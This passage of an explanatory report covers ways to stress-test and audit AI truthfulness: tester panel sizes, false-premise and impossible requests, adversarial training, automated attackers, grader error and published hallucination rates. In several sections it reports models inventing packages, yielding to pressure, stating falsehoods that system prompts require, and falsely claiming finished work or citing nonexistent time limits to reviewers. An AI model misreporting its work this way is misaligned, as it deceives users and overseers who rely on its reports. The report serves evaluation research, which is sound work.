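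A tester succeeds if the system makes at least one unhedged claim that is a negligent falsehood. If a character in a short story says that the Earth is flat, that should not count, because no reader takes it for the assistant's own claim. A false claim should also not count if the system relied on a convincing laboratory report that the tester forged.

Testers want to win and developers want to pass, so independent adjudicators have to decide, and they need to be very accurate. If each of 29 testers submitted one claim and adjudicators wrongly upheld 2% of complaints, even a model that stated no negligent falsehoods would have a 44% chance of at least one verdict against it. Careful people disagree more often than that, as when two postgraduates checked more than 120 claims for *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of models in conversations with several rounds. The checking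 took around ten hours, and they disagreed in 7.5% of cases about whether the source supported the claim. Several adjudicators should therefore review each complaint, and the developer should be able to submit evidence.

### How many testers the test needs

If exactly 10% of researchers could make the system fail, the chance that n randomly chosen testers all came away with nothing would be 0.9^n. For 28 testers this is 5.2%, and for 29 it is 4.7%. So if none of 29 testers succeeds, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of such researchers would. To allow for one success, the test needs 46 testers, because the chance of at most one success is then

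0.9^46 + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9^45 = 0.048

A test that allows two successes needs 61 testers. The table shows the chance that a system passes for different shares of all researchers who could make it fail.

| Testers | Successes allowed | 10% could succeed | 5% could succeed | 1% could succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 5% | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 5% | 41% | 98% |

A system that resists 95% of researchers exceeds Hilton's figure, but it has only a 23% chance of passing with 29 testers. Larger panels cost more but fail good systems less often. The organisers also have to choose the panel size in advance. If they start with 29 testers and recruit 17 more whenever exactly one breaks the system, a system that 10% of researchers could break passes about 7% of the time instead of 5%.

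Hilton allows one negligent falsehood per thousand claims in ordinary use. At that rate, a conversation of ten replies with ten unhedged claims each has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999^100) of containing at least one negligent falsehood, if errors are independent. A talkative system that only just met this limit would therefore come close to failing Hilton's limit for adversarial testing, even if the testers made no effort to provoke a falsehood.

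The tester figure also applies only to people working alone. Once someone publishes a working prompt, every user can copy it, including the 90% who would not have found it themselves.

### Questions that assume something false

The simplest tactic is to ask a question with a false assumption in it. WebGPT tended to accept such assumptions, as did the legal assistants that Das and colleagues tested in 2026, and stronger models still sometimes do. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the developer's own tests of the model. Mythos Preview answered 80.0% of false-premise questions honestly, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had recently made these questions harder. At a 20% failure rate, a tester who asked ten such questions would have an 89% chance of eliciting at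 least one unhedged falsehood, assuming that the failures were independent and that each contained such a falsehood.

Questions about obscure real subjects exploit this better than questions about invented ones. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and some real but obscure. The models were much more likely to decline when the subject did not exist. The researchers suspect that obscure works leave a few traces in the training text, which makes models more likely to guess, while invented ones leave none.

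Hilton did not want to count errors that only show the limits of a model's knowledge, so a false claim about an obscure paper may not be negligent. But in the same experiment, GPT-5.2 declined significantly more of the obscure questions when it could reason at length before answering. The model could evidently tell when it didn't know the answer, so a confident wrong answer from the version without reasoning is at least plausibly negligent.

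### Disputing a correct answer

Testers can also wait for a correct answer and then object to it. If the assistant says that a treaty dates from 1648 and the tester insists on 1658, the assistant may apologise and agree. Adjudicators will find this easy to judge, since the assistant's first answer proves that an AI system could have avoided the error. Developers call the tendency to agree with users sycophancy, and training on human preferences can encourage it if raters like being told they are right.

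AI judges in Carro and colleagues' panels sometimes gave up a right answer when other copies of the same model, rather than a person, disagreed.

A fair test includes objections to both right and wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, a user objects to every answer, and the model gives in 20% of the time regardless of who is right. It abandons 18 correct answers and corrects two wrong ones, so its final score is 74. A model that never gives in keeps its score of 90 but also keeps its ten wrong answers. Developers want a model that changes its answer when the user offers evidence but not when the user merely insists, so the test must also include objections with and without evidence.

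### Long conversations

Over ten rounds, a model can build on its own mistakes. Fan and colleagues studied this in three-round conversations that began with 950 questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each of the first two answers, another model read the conversation and wrote a natural follow-up question. The researchers told the models to cite sources for their factual claims. Software then picked up to five claims from each answer and checked them against the full text of the sources. It counted a claim as hallucinated if the reference was wrong or the source did not support the claim. For programming, it instead counted answers that contained an invented package, function or installation command.

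| Model | Legal cases | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

With search, most of the remaining failures involved a real source that did not support the claim. On research papers, 6.4% of GPT-5.2's claims had a faulty reference, but 51.6% had content that the source did not back up. Many papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found.

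On the three subjects that needed citations, the error rate rose as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers, because the model reads the whole conversation, including its own errors, each time it replies. The error rate fell in programming, where conversations usually began with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which left less room for invention. A tester trying to elicit falsehoods should therefore keep the conversation broad and keep asking for sources.

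These rates are hundreds of times higher than Hilton's figure for ordinary use, but the two aren't directly comparable because the questions are deliberately hard, an unsupported claim may still be true, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the table. The rise between rounds is more useful for the tester target, and it appeared after only three of the ten rounds Hilton allows.

### Pressure to say what the model does not believe

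With the tactics described so far, a model may state a falsehood because it is mistaken. Testers can also give it a reason to state something it recognises as false, for example by asking it to reassure a customer. The MASK benchmark tests whether models stay honest in such cases. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview was honest 95.4% of the time, the same as the best earlier Claude models. Opus 4.6 scored 90.3% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.1%, both lower than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

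The scores have not risen steadily since then either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that it is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows a system prompt, the hidden instructions a company writes for its assistant, when those instructions require claims that the model knows are false but judges fairly harmless.

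In Hilton's test, testers write messages but not system prompts, so this weakness might not show up there. It matters more in a company's product, where the user cannot see the instruction and has no reason to suspect it. Evans and colleagues' definition makes no exception for claims that a company asked for, so a false claim about a product's delivery time is negligent even if the system prompt required it.

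### Impossible tasks and missing tools

Now that assistants write and run programs, testers can also give them a false premise by asking for something that cannot be done. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) presents 270 such programming requests, paired with 91 similar requests that are possible. Some of the impossible requests break a mathematical law, such as a request to count the distinct items in an endless stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others name a software package that does not exist.

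Across 17 models with downloadable weights, 54% of the answers to impossible requests contained invented code or claims, and 31% were refusals. Two-thirds of the inventions, or about 36% of all the answers, came with no warning. When asked about a nonexistent JavaScript package called dotenv-vault-lite, the largest model gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. In all, 16 of the 17 models treated the package as real. An attacker who registers an invented package name can put malicious code on the computer of anyone who follows the instructions.

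Larger models were better at recognising impossible mathematics. The rate of invention on those requests fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest. For nonexistent packages and features it fell only from 88% to 61%. A model can work out that an algorithm is impossible, but it has to look up whether a package exists. Almost any assistant with web access can check a package registry, so an invented package is a clear example of a negligent falsehood.

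Dasu and colleagues also found that the wording of a request mattered more than the choice of model. Models caught 86% of misspelled package names but wrote code for 94% of invented names that were spelled plausibly. They invented code 21 percentage points more often when the request sounded like routine work than when it was phrased as a question. Of the 270 requests, 33 fooled at least 16 models. A tester with no special knowledge of a system can therefore try requests on other models first, then reuse the ones that worked. The researchers did not test the strongest commercial models, which may be harder to fool.

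A task can also be impossible because the assistant lacks a tool or material it needs. *Honesty & Hallucinations* describes 500 requests that needed an unavailable tool, such as one for querying a database, and 500 that referred to a missing attachment or left a placeholder unfilled. Claude Mythos Preview invented nothing in 84.8% of the cases with missing tools and 93.8% of those with missing material. Opus 4.6 invented nothing in 26.0% of the cases with missing tools, compared with 61.8% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Earlier models often wrote a fake command followed by a fake result, as if they had queried a real database.

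### False reports of the model's own work

These failures are especially harmful when the model makes a false claim about whether it did its job. A user can look up the date of a treaty, but few people will rerun a day's work to see whether the model tested it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests of this. In the first, OpenAI gave models programming tasks chosen to provoke misreporting and counted misleading statements in their final messages, such as false claims that they had completed an action, had checked their work or were still working in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model, made such statements at four times the rate of GPT-6 Astra. In the second, models received a task that normally needs a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. Sol failed to disclose that the tool was unavailable ten times as often as Astra.

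Both comparisons used the models' maximum reasoning effort and left out the instructions that OpenAI adds in its own products to prevent such behaviour. Astra did much better than its predecessor, but a ratio does not show how often Astra still behaves this way. A fourfold difference could mean 4% against 1%, or 80% against 20%. OpenAI says that the rates on the programming tasks should not be read as the rates in normal use.

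*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a less encouraging account of one researcher's experience on long and difficult projects, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It says the models oversold their work, failed to mention problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. When asked to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks, Opus 4.5 added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. The model's summary described this as an additive approach that kept the old versions for compatibility. In another case, a model ran a script to set up new computers, saw it fail, and reported that the job was done.

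This is one person's impression, not a measurement, and it comes from tasks the author describes as harder and more autonomous than most. Some people told the author that OpenAI's Codex coding assistant oversells less. Even so, the two sources are compatible, because OpenAI measured short tasks in which a grader can establish what the model did, while Redwood's author worked on long tasks whose results were hard to check. The author predicted that the failures that are easiest to measure would improve first. He or she gave a 70% chance that the specific behaviour described in the post would be greatly reduced within a year, but expected similar problems to persist where even experts disagree about the quality of the work.

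The systems released since then fit this forecast so far. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its previous models to falsely claim to have completed a task. But that result comes from an automated audit, and Redwood's author had found that Anthropic's earlier system cards made its models sound better behaved than they were in practice.

### Adversarial training

A developer who finds these weak spots can use them as training material. Adversarial training repeats four steps:

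1. Testers or AI attackers search for inputs that make the model state a negligent falsehood.
2. Adjudicators, or an AI grader with web access, confirm which of the claims are negligent falsehoods.
3. The developer trains the model to give a better answer to those inputs, which may be a correct claim, a hedge or a correction of the user's premise.
4. New testers search the retrained model for inputs that still work.

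For example, a tester finds that the model describes a package called dotenv-vault-lite, but the grader can't find it in the registry. The developer then trains the model to prefer an answer that says the package isn't in the registry and recommends a real one. In the next round of testing, a tester might ask about an invented function in a real package, or an invented package for another programming language.

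The training set also needs ordinary requests that look like the provocations. Without them, the model can avoid every falsehood by refusing anything that mentions an unfamiliar package. *Refusing the Impossible* checks for this with 91 requests that can be fulfilled. Across 17 models, only one of the 1,547 responses was a wrongful refusal, so there was plenty of room to make the models more cautious.

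Evans and colleagues proposed adversarial training in 2021 because it can show where a model's concept of truthfulness differs from the evaluators'. According to Hilton's *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Redwood Research was already using a similar approach, training a model to continue stories without describing injuries in order to develop methods for reaching very low failure rates. Injuries in a story are much easier to label than negligent falsehoods, so the second step is harder for truthfulness than it was for that project.

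### Automated attackers

Human testers are too slow to find rare failures. If one conversation in 10,000 goes wrong, 29 testers will almost certainly miss it, while an AI attacker that holds 100,000 conversations should find about ten cases. Evans and colleagues suggested using AI systems to produce large numbers of scenarios that provoke such failures. The attacker sends a message, reads the reply and tries again. Developers can train it by rewarding it whenever a grader finds a falsehood in the reply, but they also have to reward variety, or the attacker will keep repeating the first trick that works.

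The grader's mistakes become a serious problem at this scale. Suppose an attacker draws out 10,000 claims, of which ten are false, and the grader catches all ten but wrongly rejects 1% of the true claims. About 100 of the 110 claims it rejects are then true, and training on these labels would teach the model to retract true claims. An attacker rewarded according to the grader's verdicts will also learn to find topics where the grader is unreliable, much as the solvers in Kenton and colleagues' experiment learned to exploit their judge. People or a more careful grader therefore need to confirm the attacker's successes before anyone trains on them.

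A lie detector that reads the model's internal activity could help the attacker by showing which inputs bring the model close to stating something it does not believe. It would miss inputs that lead the model to state a falsehood it believes, and current detectors do poorly on models whose training has taught them to lie.

No search can cover every possible conversation. Evans and colleagues describe a developer who deliberately builds a system that lies only under a special condition, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests. An outside attacker is unlikely to find that condition by chance. Finding it would probably require evidence about how the developer trained the system or an understanding of the model's internal workings.

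### Whether the training carries over to new provocations

A model trained on one set of tricks may have learned to be truthful or only to recognise those tricks. Developers can check which by leaving one kind of provocation out of training, such as objections to correct answers, and then testing the model on it. The final test also needs a new panel, because if testers' successes go into training, the same testers can no longer show whether the model has become truthful in general.

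Some results suggest that the training can carry over. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein et al., 2025) compared methods on a varied set of models that state things they believe to be false, and found that fine-tuning on general examples of avoiding deception was among the most effective. Casademunt and colleagues' censored model gave much fuller answers about Chinese politics after fine-tuning on honesty examples unrelated to politics. In these cases the model already had the true answer, and training had to stop it from saying something else. It's less clear that such training would help a model notice that it doesn't know whether a package exists.

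Other evidence suggests that the gains are often narrow. The models Dasu and colleagues tested caught requests that looked suspicious and missed those that looked ordinary, so training on crude provocations might mostly teach a model to spot crude provocations. Evans and colleagues point to UnifiedQA, a system of the time that had been fine-tuned on many kinds of questions but still repeated falsehoods when the questions were unfamiliar and somewhat adversarial. They expected more capable systems to generalise better.

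Anthropic's releases are similarly uneven. Mythos 5.1 makes up missing inputs less often than earlier models but is less honest under pressure. It also declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more correct and more incorrect answers. These models differ in many ways besides their honesty training, so the comparison can't show why one weakness shrank while another grew. But it does show that a model that resists one provocation may not resist another, so developers have to test each.

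An author at Redwood ran into the same problem when trying to stop Opus 4.5 from quitting early. The model often ignored an instruction to work thoroughly. A checklist to complete before stopping helped somewhat, but the model often skipped through the later steps. Requiring a review by a second AI helped further, but the model then cited nonexistent time limits to the reviewer. These fixes changed the instructions rather than the training, but each left the model free to fail in a slightly different way, which is why the loop has to return to searching after every round.

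### Errors that the model must not defend

Evans and colleagues doubted that a system resembling today's models could avoid negligent falsehoods on every possible input, since some inputs are likely to make it behave erratically. They proposed a weaker requirement that might hold even in the worst case, which is that a system may make a mistake but must never defend it with further falsehoods.

Follow-up questions can test this. An evaluator finds an input on which the system states a falsehood and then asks about related facts. A trained model could ask the questions so that the test covers many topics. The system passes if it gives its best guess each time, makes few further negligent claims, and changes its original answer when the evidence contradicts it.

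Suppose an assistant says that a bridge opened in 1932, when it opened in 1937. The evaluator asks when construction began, and the assistant correctly says 1933. This contradicts the opening date it gave, and it should point that out. If it doesn't, the evaluator shows it a newspaper report of the opening. The assistant passes if it accepts the correction and fails if it invents an earlier, unofficial opening in 1932.

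A model that answers a follow-up question wrongly may be defending its original mistake, or it may have a misconception that makes it wrong about several related facts. Evaluators can check by asking the same questions in a new conversation that doesn't contain the mistake. If the model gets 10% of them wrong in the new conversation but 40% wrong after its mistake, the mistake is probably causing the additional falsehoods.

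This weaker demand is still valuable because users rely on follow-up questions to catch mistakes. Three questions can make an undetected mistake very unlikely if the system answers each one independently. But if it shapes its answers to fit its earlier ones, all three may agree with the mistake and make the user more confident in it.

The models that Redwood's author used met the demand only some of the time. When the author asked Opus 4.5 directly whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. When an AI reviewer pointed out the same gap, the model often made excuses, for example that the missing part was a documented limitation or that it had no time. The author also set up software that let the model stop only after it declared the whole checklist finished, and the model sometimes declared this falsely. Evans and colleagues wanted to automate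 the questioning, but these models were most likely to make excuses to an automated questioner. Evaluators would need to ask some of the questions as a human user would and compare the answers.

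## Measuring how often a deployed model states negligent falsehoods

Provoking falsehoods shows where a model is weak, but Hilton's 99.9% figure concerns ordinary use, so an auditor measuring it needs a sample of what people actually ask. The audit would have six steps. The numbers in these steps are invented, except that 7.5 claims per response is close to what OpenAI measured for GPT-5.

1. Sample real conversations. The auditor draws 10,000 responses at random from everything the model wrote for its users over several weeks.
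2. Extract the claims. A language model splits the responses into 75,000 checkable claims and leaves out fiction, opinions and anything that only repeats the user's words.
3. Set aside hedged claims. In 12,000 cases the model expressed doubt about that particular claim, which leaves 63,000.
4. Check truth. An AI grader with web access flags 689 of the 63,000 as false. People examine those 689 and confirm 60.
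5. Judge negligence. A panel of AI systems, given the information the model could have reached, recognises 48 of the 60 as probably false.
6. Report the rate and its uncertainty. The raw rate is 48 / 63,000, or 0.076%. The grader catches only 80% of falsehoods, so the auditor divides by 0.8 and gets 0.095%.

The estimate is just under Hilton's limit of 0.1%. But it rests on only 48 cases, and a model with a true rate as high as 0.12% could have produced the same result by chance. So even 63,000 claims aren't enough to show that the model meets the limit.

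### Which conversations to sample

The developer has the conversations, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI uses them to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next response. Graders then count several kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real responses to see how good the forecast was.

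The sample came from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, all from people who allow OpenAI to use their data. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, Codex, API traffic and any conversation with an attached file. It would therefore not include a lawyer's question about an uploaded contract, although a false answer could be expensive.

The sample also has to cover several weeks. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. Changes to ChatGPT's hidden instructions may explain part of this variation.

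Test questions are easier to get than private conversations, but models can often tell the two apart. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations as real or as tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. If a model is more careful when it expects someone to check, test questions will make it look more truthful than it is.

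Outside auditors generally can't see real conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. The best public substitute is WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from 1%, but not from 0.2%.

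### What to divide by

The rate of falsehoods can be very different when measured per response instead of per claim. If 0.1% of claims are false and each response contains seven claims, about 0.7% of responses (1 − 0.999^7) contain a falsehood. The claim-level rate is more useful to someone relying on one sentence, and the response-level rate to someone relying on a whole answer. Hilton's target is a rate per claim.

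A developer can lower either rate without making the model more accurate. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 responses containing 10,000 unhedged claims, and 50 of those claims, spread over 45 responses, are false.

| Change to the assistant | Claim-level rate | Response-level rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50% | 4.5% |
| Adds five obvious truths to every response | 0.33% | 4.5% |
| Makes every answer half as long | 0.50% | 2.3% |
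| Splits every answer into two messages | 0.50% | 2.4% |
| Hedges half of its claims, including 40 of the false ones | 0.20% | 1.0% |

These tricks become visible when evaluations also report figures such as the average number of true claims per response, the share of claims with a hedge, and how often the hedged claims are true. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, gives the first figure. GPT-5's reasoning version made 7.2 correct claims per response and its predecessor o3 made 7.7, so GPT-5's much lower error rate did not come from much shorter answers.

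The denominator also depends on how the software splits a sentence into claims. "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" could count as one claim or as three. If the year were wrong, the error rate for the sentence would be 100% in the first case and 33% in the second. Two models' error rates are comparable only if the same software extracted the claims from both.

In a second set of tests for GPT-5, OpenAI told the model extracting claims to list only those relevant to the user's request. Claims about the assistant's own work, such as "I ran the tests and they passed", are relevant and often important, but a grader can't check them on the web, so the auditor needs a log of what the assistant did.

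### Weighting falsehoods by severity

Both rates count a slightly inaccurate claim the same as a wildly false one. To distinguish them, Evans and colleagues describe weighting each claim by (1 − accuracy)^a, where accuracy is the evaluators' score for the claim and a controls how much more a severe falsehood counts.

With a = 1, ten claims with an accuracy of 0.9 weigh as much as one completely false claim. With a = 2, it takes a hundred, because each weighs only 0.01. An exponent below 1 gives slight inaccuracies more weight, so with a = 0.5 about three of these claims weigh as much as one completely false claim. The shop assistant's claim about the sunhat, which evaluators scored at 0.23, would weigh 0.77 with a = 1 and 0.59 with a = 2.

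The choice of weighting can decide whether a model appears to meet a target. Suppose that of 10,000 claims, 100 have an accuracy of 0.9, five are completely false, and the rest are fully accurate. The rate is 1.05% if every inaccurate claim counts equally, 0.15% if claims are weighted with a = 1, and 0.06% with a = 2. Hilton's target is unweighted, so a developer who reports a weighted rate should also publish the unweighted rate and the value of a.

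The weight measures how far a statement is from the truth, not how much harm it could cause. A drug dose that is off by a tenth might score 0.9 for accuracy and still injure someone. An auditor who wants to account for harm needs a second weight for it.

### How many claims the audit needs

If exactly 0.1% of claims were negligent falsehoods, the chance of finding none among n independent claims would be 0.999^n. This falls below 5% at n = 2,995. An auditor who checks about 3,000 claims and finds no negligent falsehood can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

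A good model will often fail this test. A model whose true rate of negligent falsehoods is 0.05%, half of what Hilton allows, has only a 22% chance of making 2,995 claims without one. A test with a larger sample can allow some negligent falsehoods and still give 95% confidence that the rate is within Hilton's limit, and it will fail good models less often.

| Independent claims | Negligent falsehoods allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.02% |
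|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 22% | 55% |
| 10,513 | 5 | 57% | 98% |
| 16,962 | 10 | 77% | over 99% |

These numbers are based on the assumption that each claim is true or false independently of the others, which is wrong for claims from the same response. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of the dates in the biography it writes will be wrong. Errors in Google's AI Overviews cluster in the same way.

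Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the claims in a response fail independently and 1 if they all stand or fall together. With m claims per response, a sample is worth fewer independent claims than it contains:

effective number of claims = claims / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With seven claims per response and ρ = 0.2, a sample of 3,000 claims gives about as much information as 1,360 independent claims. If ρ were 1, it would give only as much as 429, the number of responses. At ρ = 0.2, an auditor would need about 6,600 claims without a failure to reach the same 95% confidence.

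The auditor has to guess ρ in advance, because a sample with no falsehoods can't show whether falsehoods cluster. Checking one randomly chosen claim from each of 3,000 responses, preferably from 3,000 different users, is safer. A claim in a long response is then less likely to be selected than one in a short response, so the auditor should sample long responses more often to compensate. This design leaves most of the extracted claims unchecked, but extracting claims takes much less work than checking them.

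### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Nobody is likely to check tens of thousands of claims by hand, so an AI grader has to do most of the work. Its mistakes matter enormously when falsehoods are rare. Suppose that a grader catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 1% of true ones. If 0.1% of claims are false, it reports

0.001 × 0.80 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.01079

or about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Nearly all the claims it flags are true.

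If s is the share of falsehoods the grader catches and f is the share of true claims it wrongly flags, the auditor can work backwards:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f) = (0.01079 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.001

This calculation works only if the auditor knows f almost exactly. If f were 0.9% instead of 1%, the same report would imply a true rate of 0.23%, more than twice Hilton's limit. If f were 1.05%, it would imply 0.04%. To estimate f to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to check about 150,000 true claims.

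It takes far less work to have people check only the flagged claims, as in step 4. Among 100,000 claims, this grader flags 1,079, and careful reviewers would find that 80 of them are false. The reviewers must also be very accurate, so each flag needs more than one. If they wrongly judged 5% of the 999 true claims to be false, they would add about 50 to the count of falsehoods.

In this example, the grader also missed 20 falsehoods among the 98,921 claims it did not flag. Rechecking a random 3,000 of those claims would most likely turn up one or none. The auditor can instead plant known errors and count how many the grader catches, as Huang and colleagues did when they tested human specialists. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, in which case the audit would overestimate the catch rate and report too few falsehoods.

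A grader can also seem reliable only because the model it grades often makes false claims. If 10% of claims were false, about 90% of the same grader's flags would be correct. When 0.1% of claims are false, about 7% of its flags are correct. Developers therefore need to validate their graders again as their models improve.

Developers have published little about how often their graders are wrong. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with that model, people who independently checked the grader's claims agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. Among the disagreements, OpenAI found that the grader tended to identify more errors correctly than the people did. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agreement rate gives neither s nor f, so it can't be used to correct the published results.

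The 75% agreement is also hard to reconcile with a random sample of claims. The grader marked at most 13% of any model's claims as wrong in that evaluation. If it disagreed with the checkers on 25% of a similar sample, at least 12% of the sample must have been claims that the grader accepted and the checkers rejected. That doesn't fit with the grader finding more errors than the checkers did. The checked sample probably contained an unusually large share of claims the grader had flagged. Separate agreement figures for accepted and rejected claims, like those Amatya and colleagues gave for their checker, would be more useful.

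Some graders also make mistakes because of how developers prepare the data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast an increase in fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspected that some of these were false alarms that occurred because personal details had been removed from the conversations. For instance, a grader might mark a correct name as fabricated if software has deleted that name from the user's message.

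Finally, graders cannot always tell whether a claim is true. OpenAI's second set of GPT-5 tests let the grader answer "unsure". If an auditor finds 12 false claims among 10,000 and cannot settle another 288, the true rate lies between 0.12% and 3%. Dropping the unsettled claims would give about 0.12%, but obscure claims are probably both harder to settle and more likely to be false, so the auditor should report both ends of the range.

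### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI tested GPT-5 with web browsing on, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The claim-level rate counts both major and minor errors, while the response-level rate counts only responses with at least one major error. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) applied a similar method to GPT-5.2 and gave the results in charts. The table's December figures come from Aigazine, a news site that reported the charts' values.

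| Model and date of the evaluation | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5 main (the fast version), August 2025 | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3, August 2025 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, December 2025 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, December 2025 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

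OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), approximately supports the response-level figures. It says that 91.2% of GPT-5.1's answers and 93.9% of GPT-5.2's were free of errors with search, which means 8.8% and 6.1% contained errors. The first matches Aigazine's figure, and the second is slightly higher than its 5.8%, possibly because the announcement used the highest reasoning setting. The announcement doesn't confirm the claim-level figure of 0.8%. It says only that claim-level error rates are far lower than response-level ones.

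GPT-5 Thinking appears twice in the table. Between August and December, its claim-level rate fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, but its response-level rate rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. A better model or a more lenient grader would have lowered both rates, so OpenAI must have changed something else, such as the prompts, the way it splits answers into claims, or how it separates major from minor errors.

In the August figures, GPT-5 made 7.2 correct claims per response with an error rate of 4.5%, or about 0.34 wrong claims per response. That is about seven for every response with a major error, so most of the wrong claims must have been minor or concentrated in a few responses. If responses in December still contained seven or eight claims, the two December rates imply only about one wrong claim for every response with a major error. This would make sense if the December count left out most minor errors. The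 model may also have changed, because OpenAI compares new models with the latest versions of old ones.

In OpenAI's December evaluation, which presumably treated both models alike, GPT-5.2 made about 27% fewer wrong claims than GPT-5 and had about 21% fewer responses with a major error. Comparing GPT-5's August result with GPT-5.2's December result instead would be misleading. Errors would seem to have fallen by 82% as a share of claims, from 4.5% to 0.8%, but to have risen as a share of responses, from 4.8% to 5.8%.

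The choice of questions matters as much. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows that GPT-5 Thinking got between 0.7% and 1.0% of its claims wrong on public test questions that ask for biographies and detailed explanations. In the same month, also with browsing, the rate was 4.5% on prompts like those of real users. Real users may ask about messier subjects than test writers do, although OpenAI also graded the two tests differently. The error rate on the realistic prompts was four to six times what an auditor with only the public questions would have found.

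Search also makes a large difference. According to OpenAI's announcement, 12.0% of GPT-5.2's answers and 12.7% of GPT-5.1's contained errors without it. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025), citing Mashable, describes GPT-5.1 as averaging "12.7% hallucinations", which a reader could easily take to mean that one claim in eight is false. The figure is the share of answers with at least one error when the model cannot search.

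OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 with browsing had a hallucination rate below 1% in five subjects, including law, finance and news. This is encouraging for subjects in which errors can be harmful, though 1% is still ten times Hilton's limit.

### Conversations that users flagged

In its 2026 system cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began measuring hallucinations on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. Because these conversations contain many failures, a modest sample can show whether a new model is better. OpenAI expects error rates on them to be much higher than in real use, according to the GPT-6 Astra card.

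These tests cannot give a deployment rate, because OpenAI does not say what share of all conversations they represent or how often the model errs in the rest. With both numbers, an auditor could combine them. Suppose that 2% of claims come from error-prone conversations, where 5% are false, and that 0.05% of all other claims are false. The overall rate is then

0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.05% = 0.149%

Sampling heavily from the error-prone group and correcting for it this way is often more efficient than sampling at random. Williams and colleagues suggest the same technique for estimating rare, severe failures. Without the shares, a reader learns only which model did better on the hard cases.

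Even that comparison can be unfair to the model whose answers were flagged. Suppose two models each answer 5% of all questions wrongly, but share only a fifth of their mistakes. Users flag the first model's wrong answers, and a tester then puts those questions to both models. If the first repeats its error 70% of the time and the second makes one 20% of the time, the second appears to make less than a third as many errors, although the two are equally accurate overall. The effect on OpenAI's comparisons depends on how many of the flagged answers came from the older model in each pair. The cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra also report how often a model reproduces the exact error that a user flagged, and this measure is particularly affected.

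Users also flag only the errors they notice, so the set leaves out false claims that nobody recognised. These can include invented but believable statistics, which are among the falsehoods a truthful model most needs to avoid.

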